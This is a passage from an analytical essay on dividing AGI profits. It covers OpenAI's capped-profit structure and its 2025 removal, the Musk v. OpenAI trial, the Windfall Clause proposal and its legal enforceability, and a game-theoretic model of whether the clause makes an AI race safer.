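### One lab under three sets of assumptions

A hypothetical lab has just built AGI. Its investors put in $100 billion five years ago and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere. AGI creates a surplus of $10 trillion a year, and the world's wealth is $500 trillion. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the surplus stays constant and that a later rival would have caught up completely.

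The assessment rewards developers for their contribution and investors for waiting and taking risk. It then charges developers and investors together for the danger they imposed on Americans, using the regulators' figure of $13 million per death.

| Step | Favorable to developers | Mixed | Favorable to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much earlier AGI arrived | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Extra surplus | $20 trillion | $10 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
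| Developers' part of the credit | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Developers' reward | $12 trillion | $3 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Chance of success when investors paid | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Investors' reward | $3.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Risk of death imposed on each American | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Charge for that risk | Almost nothing | $0.4 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
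| Total reward | $15.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion | Nothing |
| Part of the world's wealth | 3% | 0.7% | 0% |

All three columns use the same method, and a reasonable person could defend most of the numbers in each. To see which assumption matters most, we can start from the mixed case and change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Least favorable to developers | Most favorable to developers |
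|---|---|---|
| How much earlier AGI arrived | $1.1 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Developers' part of the credit | $1.9 trillion | $6.4 trillion |
| Chance of success | $2.9 trillion | $5.8 trillion |
| Danger to the public | Nothing | $3.8 trillion |

The size of the reward varies most with the date at which a rival would have built AGI, over a range of $5.3 trillion. Only the assumption about danger to the public can eliminate the reward on its own. The reward also depends heavily on what we think makes people deserve it. If we reward effort and pay each of 5,000 employees $5 million, the developers' reward falls from $3 trillion to $25 billion.

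But whether the reward is a fixed sum or a percentage matters more than any of these. If wealth grows a hundredfold, a lasting 0.7% is worth about $340 trillion, while a fixed $3.4 trillion stays the same unless someone reinvests it. A negotiator for the lab could concede every disputed number in the mixed column except the charge for danger, accept a reward of about $0.3 trillion, and still get the lab far more than a fixed $3.4 trillion by taking the reward as a lasting percentage.

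An earlier promise could raise the total. If the law had guaranteed investors twenty times their money, they would receive $2 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion, and the mixed total would be about $4.6 trillion. The extra $1.2 trillion would be paid to keep the promise, not because the investors deserved it.

### Mistakes that change the total

It is easy to count an input twice. In the mixed case, crediting capital with a third of the $10 trillion in extra surplus and then adding $0.8 trillion for the investors' risk would pay investors twice for the same $100 billion. Defenders of the public can make the same mistake by asking developers for another fee for training data, which is already counted in the 70% of the credit that the mixed case gives to capital and the commons.

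A market price may reflect market power, but people also treat it as proof that a reward is deserved. In one version of Bostrom's model, the government backs a single AGI company, limits its rivals' access to chips and waives competition law. The company's shares would probably rise sharply on the day of the announcement, even though its engineers had done nothing new.

Developers can owe the public a great deal and still deserve some of the wealth, just as a family that owes the bank 70% of the value of its house still owns the other 30%. In the mixed case, the developers' 30% of the credit is worth $3 trillion before subtracting the charge for danger.

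## Capping investors' returns: the OpenAI case

OpenAI tried to settle in advance how much its investors could earn from AGI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but its founders soon decided they needed investors' money to pay for computing power and staff. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that would sell stakes to investors and limit their returns.

### The 2019 rules

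The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and those who did couldn't vote on whether to pay investors.

Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

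The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put in $50 million at a company value of $1 billion, according to Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*. At that price, $10 million bought 1% of the company. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, the cap on a $10 million stake would take effect only after the stake had returned $1 billion. Ignoring later investors, the payments would work like this:

| Total the company pays out | Investor with a $10 million stake | Nonprofit's gain from the cap on that stake |
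|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The investor takes 1% of the first $100 billion, and after that the 1% goes to the nonprofit. The investor might also have to wait a long time to be paid. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) explained that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it had built AGI.

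### A limited reward for risk

The cap gave investors a fixed sum instead of a lasting percentage, and the choice between the two mattered most for the hypothetical lab above. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid what it owed to investors and employees. Investors would be more like lenders who charge a lot for risk than like permanent owners.

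This structure fits the view that investors deserve payment for bearing risk and that the rest belongs to humanity. OpenAI justified the multiple of 100 by the risks it faced. By the earlier break-even formula, that multiple is fair if the chance of success over ten years is about 2.6%. TechCrunch suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have worked as well, which by the same formula would be fair if the chance were about 26% or 13%, respectively.

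Khosla's account supports the higher figure. He told Lazarus that the check was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he sent his own backers a letter apologizing and admitting how foolhardy the deal looked. He wrote the letter before anyone knew the outcome, so it is good evidence of the risk.

It is less obvious that paying the nonprofit amounts to paying humanity. Its directors decide how to spend the money, and the public doesn't elect them. If everyone has an equal claim to the remainder, letting a small board choose which diseases to study is an odd way to honor that claim, even if the board chooses well.

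### What the cap left out

The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, wasn't part of that round. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed to get $92 billion from about $13 billion invested. That is about seven times its money, which would be a fair return if the chance of success over ten years were 37%. The caps fell as success became more likely, as they should if they reward risk.

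But a lower multiple can still produce a much larger payout. Microsoft's $92 billion is 92 times the $1 billion that the investor with $10 million could receive at a cap of 100. In a 2019 email among the court records that GeekWire examined, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so not very constraining. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, whether capped profits were acceptable, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune (2026).

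The cap also applied only to Microsoft's return on its investment. Hood expected Microsoft to make far more by selling cloud computing to OpenAI, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it. If Microsoft charges 10% more than the lowest price it would have accepted, it will collect about $23 billion in excess profit, which a cap on investment returns would not have limited.

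OpenAI also capped employees' returns but announced no multiple for them. An investor's cap is a multiple of the money invested, but employees contribute work rather than money. If a researcher and an office manager joined in the same week and received the same stake, they would presumably have the same maximum reward, even if the researcher's idea made AGI possible. Someone who thinks people deserve rewards for their contribution would need a different rule for staff.

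### Raising the cap by 20% a year

In November 2023, The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After n increases, a cap of 100 becomes

100 × 1.2^n

After ten increases, the cap would be 619 times the original investment. The investor with $10 million could then receive up to $6.19 billion instead of $1 billion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would gain $3.8 billion from the cap on that stake instead of $9 billion.

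A reasonable argument for some annual increase in the cap is that OpenAI could delay payment by reinvesting its profits, and $1 billion in ten years is worth less than $1 billion now. But an investor who can earn 10% elsewhere needs only a 10% annual increase to make up for the delay. At 20%, the investor does better the longer the company waits, if it eventually makes enough to reach the cap.

A cap that rises this fast may never take effect. If a stake is worth 86 times its original price when the increases begin, and its value grows by 15% a year, it will be worth 348 times the original price ten years later but will be further below the cap than before.

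OpenAI announced the original cap on its website but hadn't publicly acknowledged the 20% increases when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared. Evidence of them emerged at a trial in May 2026. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president had mentioned a 20% annual increase in a footnote to a January 2023 memo for his board. Anyone relying on the 2019 announcement would have thought OpenAI's promise to the public much more generous than it had become.

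### When the cap began to cost investors money

If OpenAI's first investors had kept their full percentage of the company, their stake would have been worth 100 times what they put in when OpenAI was worth $100 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* put their paper return at 86 times, based on the $86 billion valuation of a planned share sale in late 2023. Without dilution, the return would have reached about 300 times in the spring of 2025, when the company was worth about $300 billion, and 500 times that October, when it was worth $500 billion.

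But new shares probably diluted the stakes of OpenAI's first investors. If they had lost half of their original percentage by October 2025, their multiple would have been 250. If they had been diluted sevenfold, as Anthropic's first investors were, it would have been 71, still below the cap. Depending on the dilution, the cap would start to limit their returns at a valuation between $100 billion and $700 billion, before counting any 20% increase.

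When OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, Microsoft received shares worth about $135 billion, and their value could keep rising. Under the cap, the most Microsoft could have collected at that point was about $110 billion, which was its early 2023 target of $92 billion plus one 20% increase.

A cap can cost investors money years before the company pays out anything. Nobody would pay $3 billion for a stake that can never return more than $1 billion, so the price of a capped stake stops rising near the limit. The newest investors have the most reason to object, because they buy at a high price. Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* explains that the old structure would have kept investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank from making major gains.

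### How the cap ended

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to unwind the capped-profit structure. The plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees, Nobel laureates and civil society leaders objected in an open letter, "Not for Private Gain". They argued that no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. Many people would see the loss of control as a stronger objection than the loss of money, since a charity can't buy that control back.

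The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, also resisted. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control but that everyone would hold ordinary stock. Altman argued that the capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many strong companies were building it.

If competition keeps OpenAI's profits small, though, they will never reach the cap, and investors lose nothing by keeping it. Their wish to remove it suggests that they thought very large profits were still possible. Competition also reduces what any one lab can claim to have contributed, which is a reason to lower the cap rather than remove it. Altman's argument is stronger when applied to recruitment, because investors and researchers may go to rival labs that offer stock with uncapped returns. OpenAI might then never make the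 profits that its nonprofit would share in.

Investors used that threat. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, half of it on the condition that OpenAI restructure and remove the cap. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of new models.

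OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at that date:

| Holder | Part of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Other investors, current and former employees | 47% | $235 billion |

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price in the future. The foundation's warrant gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI's public description doesn't give the number of shares the warrant covers. If the company's total number of shares stays the same, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the warrant to pay anything.

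By June 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and had confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune (2026). During the trial that spring, its lawyers put the foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion. That is about 23% of $852 billion, so new shares may have diluted the foundation's 26%.

### What the nonprofit gave up and gained

Trial evidence makes it possible to estimate whether the nonprofit got a good deal. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion to meet everyone's targets. Microsoft's target was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or 2.2% of the total. The nonprofit would receive the remainder only after all the targets were met.

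Suppose OpenAI pays each party in proportion to its target until it has paid out the $275 billion. The nonprofit's income then depends on how much the company pays out over its lifetime, and on whether it does so before the 20% increases have raised the total much. Ten increases would raise the $275 billion to $1.7 trillion.

| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit under the 2023 caps | Nonprofit after ten 20% increases | Foundation with 26% of the shares |
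|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion (low) | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $65 billion |
| $1 trillion (middle) | $731 billion | $22 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion (very high) | $9.7 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit gained a great deal from the change at the low value but lost several trillion dollars at the very high value. The warrant couldn't have made up that loss. At $10 trillion, the other shareholders would still keep their 74% of the first $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion, however many shares the warrant covered. That would leave the nonprofit at most $6.3 trillion, compared with $8.3 trillion under the old rules even after ten increases in the cap.

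In the middle case, the 20% increases matter more than the removal of the cap. Ten of them reduce the nonprofit's income from $731 billion to $22 billion, and the new shares then raise it to $260 billion. People often disagree about the 2025 deal because they compare it with different starting points. The nonprofit gets $471 billion less than under the original promise but, if the payments came after ten years, $238 billion more than under the rules that applied by 2025.

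These figures are rough. They leave out investors who joined after 2023, whose capped returns would also have been paid before the remainder. If those investors had put in $50 billion with a cap of five times their money, for instance, another $250 billion would have gone to them first, and the $731 billion would have fallen to $481 billion. The last column also leaves out future dilution of the foundation's shares.

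In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, defends the exchange by arguing that the foundation gets money sooner. He writes that the foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. Under the old rules, the nonprofit might have waited decades for a remainder and received nothing.

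The company may also grow larger without the cap. Suppose it pays out $10 trillion with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit receives $2.6 trillion of that. Under the old rules with ten increases in the cap, the nonprofit would have received the same amount if the company had paid out about $4.3 trillion. The exchange was therefore worth it in this case only if keeping the cap would have reduced OpenAI's eventual payouts by more than half. That is possible if SoftBank and others had withdrawn and a rival had built AGI first, but it is a lot to assume.

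David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, criticized the division before the cap was removed. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was 15 times as important as the nonprofit's, since Microsoft's target was 15 times as high. The nonprofit's target was 100 times the value assigned to its early research, $60.8 million. But the research that persuaded everyone else to invest may have cost little to do. OpenAI could fairly reply that the nonprofit would have received the remainder in addition to its target.

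Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that Microsoft took a risk when nobody else would, and that its return could easily have been zero. That is a good reason for a large return, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft needed the cap removed later. Microsoft had already accepted the risk for a return of about seven times its money, so anything beyond that is excess profit.

The change also affected who controls the technology. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft's first agreements gave it no rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added those rights. They now run until 2032. The public therefore lost a protection, and no estimate of the nonprofit's income includes that loss.

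### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business that enriched insiders. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted the court to make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the foundation, remove both men, and dismantle the for-profit company.

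Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, had himself supported the idea of a for-profit company, and objected only after founding a competitor. They also pointed to the foundation's $200 billion stake, which makes it one of the richest charities in the world.

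The comparison with a museum selling its Picassos is incomplete, because the foundation still appoints the company's directors. How much that power matters depends on whether the foundation would ever use it against the company. After the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though OpenAI promised that a second would leave the company's board within a year.

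On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict doesn't show that the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

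### Who can change a cap

From the start, OpenAI kept the right to change its structure, warning in its 2019 announcement that it might do so as the world changed. Some flexibility was sensible because nobody knew how AI would develop, but the people who were supposed to receive the remainder had no vote on the changes.

An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the records that GeekWire examined, gave investors approval rights over major decisions, including changes to the company's structure and payments to partners. Votes depended on how much each investor had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions on its own. To offer new investors ordinary shares, the nonprofit therefore needed terms that Microsoft would also accept.

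The nonprofit's legal control was also weaker than it looked, because a board may be unable to enforce a company's rules if the staff and the money can leave. In November 2023, the board fired Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow, hundreds of employees said they would leave, and the board reinstated him within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, testified that Microsoft's offer had made the employees' threats more credible. Microsoft executives then gave their views on candidates for the new board, though Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for those views and that the board could have ignored them.

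A profit cap reverses the time-consistency problem, in which a government breaks its promise to investors after they succeed. A company promises the public all profits above a limit when few people expect it to reach that limit, so the promise costs its investors almost nothing. Once the company gets close, the investors can gain billions by changing the promise, while each member of the public has only a tiny amount at stake and probably doesn't know about it.

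OpenAI might have limited the damage by removing the cap only for new investments. Earlier investors had already put in their money and agreed to capped returns, so they were not entitled to more and needed no further incentive. Instead, all shareholders now hold the same kind of stock. Some early investors may have received fewer shares because of their old caps, but their future gains are no longer limited.

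To last after the company succeeds, a cap on returns needs an outsider who can veto changes and doesn't depend on the company's investors for money. The attorneys general came closest to that role at OpenAI, and they are probably why the nonprofit kept control. But their job was to protect a charity's assets, and they accepted a fixed percentage for the nonprofit in place of everything above the cap. A better contract would also set any annual increase in the cap at a normal rate of return when investors sign, and require the company to publish every amendment.

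OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are still capped, at $38 billion under their new deal, according to a report cited by GeekWire. That limit protects OpenAI and its shareholders, who have lawyers, votes and a strong interest in keeping it.

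## Promising profits in advance: the Windfall Clause

OpenAI's cap limited how much each investor could take out. Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises, in a contract with an outside body, to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous.

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which proposes a "common good principle" that people should develop AI that far exceeds human ability only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Bostrom suggested that a company could honor the principle by paying its shareholders as usual up to a very high limit, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and sharing anything above that with everyone. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked this out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, though they say they aren't very confident that companies should adopt it.

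### How large a windfall has to be

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2019 paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, defines a windfall as profit that a company couldn't earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. The longer 2020 report with the same title counts a company's yearly profit before tax as a windfall if it is about 1% or more of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion.

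A limit tied to the size of the world economy stays meaningful if AI makes everyone much richer, but it also lets a company keep more profit. If world output rose a hundredfold, a company could earn $120 trillion a year and still owe less than 1% of it. Under Bostrom's fixed limit of a trillion dollars, nearly all of that money would go to humanity.

Labs have to make the promise before anyone knows which of them will win. Suppose ten labs each have a 10% chance of earning $6 trillion a year, and the clause would take $1 trillion of that. Signing now costs each lab an expected $100 billion a year. Once one lab has won, signing would cost it the full $1 trillion a year, so it would refuse, even though the other nine would be in favor because they would pay nothing. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, mentions that acting early has a drawback,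 since few people yet see why the project is important.

### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues offer a schedule of rates as an illustration. It works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. A company that earns 5% of gross world product, or $6 trillion, would owe the following:

| Profit as a part of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
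|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $4,800 billion | $960 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | $6,000 billion | $970.8 billion |

The company would give away 16.2% of its profit, or about $118 a year for each person in the world, and keep about $5 trillion before tax.

Companies with smaller profits would owe little. In the hypothetical year described earlier, the whole AI industry earned $300 billion in normal returns and excess profit. If a single company had earned all of that, it would have owed $1.8 billion. In 2020 only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, had profits above the first bracket.

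The schedule also applies to each company separately. One company that earned 9% of gross world product would owe about $1.9 trillion, but ten companies that earned 0.9% each would owe $96 billion in total. The clause therefore works as insurance against one company dominating, and would do very little if the profits were spread across several rich companies.

### Why directors may sign

American directors have to act in their company's interest, so it seems shareholders could sue over a promise to give away a trillion dollars. Most of the legal analysis concerns Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Courts there give directors wide discretion and accept that gifts can help a company by earning goodwill. The gifts must be reasonable, and judges use the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on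 this question, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum, although by one estimate the gift was 15% to 17% of the company's net income. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases where shareholders had challenged it.

A payment of 16% of profits might still fail that test in the year it fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead consider the promise's expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him over $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

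*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the most generous American corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

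The argument is much weaker for a leading lab today. With a 20% chance of a windfall and a ten-year wait, the same method gives a cost of about $340 billion. Directors would need to expect very large benefits to justify that, and a court might doubt those benefits. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to accept the cost because of the company's public purpose.

Shareholders who object would probably have to sue within three years of the company signing the clause. Later payments would not restart that period, because under Delaware law a company does not commit a new wrong each time it carries out an old contract.

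### Why a company might want to

The clause could make a company more popular with customers and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study that found companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Labs that compete for a few thousand researchers are unlikely to save that much, but some of those researchers do care whether their employer is socially responsible.

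Fear of the expropriation that Bostrom warns about is probably a better reason. If a company had already promised a share to people in every country, fewer of them would want it broken up. The report gives a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made so much from uranium for the first atomic bombs that its profits became a political danger. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

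O'Keefe said in 2019 that he had described the clause informally at a few places and that reactions were generally positive. But people can approve of the clause without committing to anything, and a company has less interest in signing as its chance of winning rises.

### Enforcing the promise and escaping it

American courts tend to enforce promises to charities, especially when the charity has begun to rely on the money. The body that receives the payments would be a party to the contract and could sue to enforce it. This is an advantage over OpenAI's cap, which gave the public no such representative. But two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so the receiving body must be independent of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a third party the right to sue the managers of the fund if they neglect its purpose.

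A company could try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a subsidiary, but the contract can prevent this by counting the profits of the whole corporate group. Paying the money out to shareholders first would be illegal, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help much, since the sale price would count as profit.

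Stopping people from leaving is harder, as OpenAI's board found when it fired Altman. Staff at a company that had signed the clause could take their knowledge to one that hadn't, long before there was any windfall to share.

Investors can also prefer companies that haven't signed, because those companies can offer higher returns. One solution is to exempt shares issued after signing from the clause. In the comments on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's online summary of the proposal, a former equity analyst who writes as Larks showed how a company could abuse that exemption. If it has 80 shares when it signs and issues 10 more, its top rate falls from 50% to 44.4%. A startup that signs in its first month and sells shares for ten years could reduce the affected shares to around 1% of the total, then buy those back. O'Keefe replied that a company could put a special class of low-value shares in trust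 on the day it signs.

Larks also objected that the clause would discourage investment. A project that earns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the clause. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product. At the clause's lower rate of 20%, the same project would return 11%, compared with 15% without the clause.

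None of these safeguards would matter if the company became too powerful for courts to control. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the receiving body access to any AI that could help the company in a lawsuit, which shows how unequal they think the two sides could be.

### A donation or a debt

O'Keefe and colleagues call the payment a donation and say that signing the clause goes beyond a company's duty. That assumes the profits rightfully belong to the company.

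The rates don't depend on who produced the profit, which is the first thing someone who thinks people deserve rewards for their contributions would want to know. A pioneer that brought AGI forward by two years would pay the same as a company that earned an equal profit by buying up its rivals. A 16% payment might be a generous gift from the pioneer, while the other company might still keep most of the profit it didn't deserve. Mulligan, who thinks the income AI companies deserve is plausibly small, could hardly accept a schedule that lets the winner keep 84%.

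A defender of the common inheritance would object to both the amount and the word "donation". A company that owes the money can't choose who gets it or expect gratitude, as a donor can. In the earlier example with one lab, the commons received 38.3% of the credit. If that share applied to the company's $6 trillion, it would owe the public $2.3 trillion, more than twice what the clause would pay, though the gains to users might count toward that debt.

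The reasons given in the 2020 report sound more like grounds for a debt. Taxpayers paid for basic research and trained the engineers, and humanity bore the risk. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a summary of a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, makes the point about risk more strongly, arguing that if you force people to take a risk, fairness requires you to give them a share of any reward. But if a company owes people for endangering them, that debt shouldn't disappear when its profits are merely large. Under the schedule, a company that endangered everyone and earned $600 billion would owe only $4.8 billion.

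Calling the payment a donation has a practical advantage because a company can sign without admitting that it owes anyone anything, and people who believe it does owe something can still take the money. The two sides would disagree again when they had to decide who chooses the recipients.

### A model of the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a model in which the clause makes a race to build AI safer, a benefit separate from fairness. Companies in the model often gain by signing it.

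They started from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several companies race to build a transformative AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Care slows a company down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

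Winning safely is worth 1 to a company. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the company minds losing. If e is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the next company by a margin Δ, the leader chooses

care = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a small margin and bitter rivals takes the most risk.

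A clause requires the winner to give away a fraction τ of the prize. Companies may like the causes that receive the money less than they like keeping it, so the model includes a second number, d, for how much they mind the donation. If d is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to every company, whether it won or lost. The clause then has the same effect on the race as reducing enmity to

e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

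Because part of the prize now goes to causes that everybody values, losing hurts less and the leader can afford to be more careful. With a margin of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and d at 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| Part of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the leader | Value to each other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16% | 46% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
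| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging about 65%, because keeping part of a safe prize is worth more than keeping all of one that will probably be destroyed. More generally, Bova and colleagues found that whenever some clause would benefit a leader who knows everyone's ability, the leader prefers the smallest clause that makes the race completely safe.

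Companies can also sign before they know who is ahead. In a typical race between two companies, both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value each donated dollar at 60 cents or more. The case for signing gets stronger as the race gets more dangerous, whether because there are more competitors, their abilities are closer or there is more enmity between them. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that companies don't wait for others to go first. A commenter on *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* suggested the same condition for the largest owners of AI companies, who would each give up some power only if the others did.

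The results depend on very large pledges. The 16% row shows what the 2020 schedule would require of a firm whose profits equal 5% of gross world product. In this example, that pledge raises the chance of avoiding disaster by only six percentage points. Someone who wants the clause mainly for safety should therefore want much higher rates than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues show that companies seldom gain by abandoning the clause during the race, even after they learn who is ahead. But a company that has already won safely gets a payoff of 1 by breaking its promise and 0.87 by keeping it. Bova and colleagues recognize this danger and reply that companies have a strong reason to find ways to bind themselves beforehand. A leader that is far enough ahead to be fully careful anyway also gains nothing by signing.

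### Whether the clause would enrich chief executives

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 essay, disputes the assumption that everyone values the donations equally. It predicts that the chief executive will decide in practice where the money goes.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of the company that earns $6 trillion. Without the clause, the founder's share of the profit is $600 billion. With the clause, it falls to about $503 billion, but the founder may also direct $971 billion in donations. The founder can't spend the donations on luxuries, but very rich people often care more about changing the world, and "for the benefit of humanity" could cover almost any political cause. The donations would come out of the profits of all the shareholders, including pension funds, but one person would control them.

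Rivals would then have more reason to race. A chief executive who loses to a normal company can at least own some of its shares through a retirement fund. Losing to a competitor that will spend a trillion dollars a year on causes the executive hates is much worse. In the model, if rivals mind the winner's donations as much as its profits, the clause doesn't make losing less painful, so it doesn't make the leader more careful.

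One commenter replied that the 2020 report never gives the chief executive this power. Its three sketches all send the money to outside bodies:

- a fund whose experts make grants to the most effective projects
- a "Windfall Trust" that has every living person as an equal beneficiary
- a group of teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals

The author answered that managers would strongly influence how their company set up such a body. Another commenter asked whether board oversight would help. The author doubted it, because many technology founders control their boards through extra votes or fill them with friends.

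The essay's remedy is for companies to name the recipients in advance, and ideally for all of them to name the same ones. Equal cash payments to everyone would meet the objection almost completely, since no executive could steer them and rivals would have little reason to fear them. But O'Keefe and colleagues list some influence over the spending as a way to persuade companies to sign. Offering a chief executive more control makes the company more likely to sign, but it also makes rivals trust the result less.

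Even a perfectly neutral fund would leave the company in control of the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal shares the benefits and leaves the question of control for later.

### What companies and founders have promised so far

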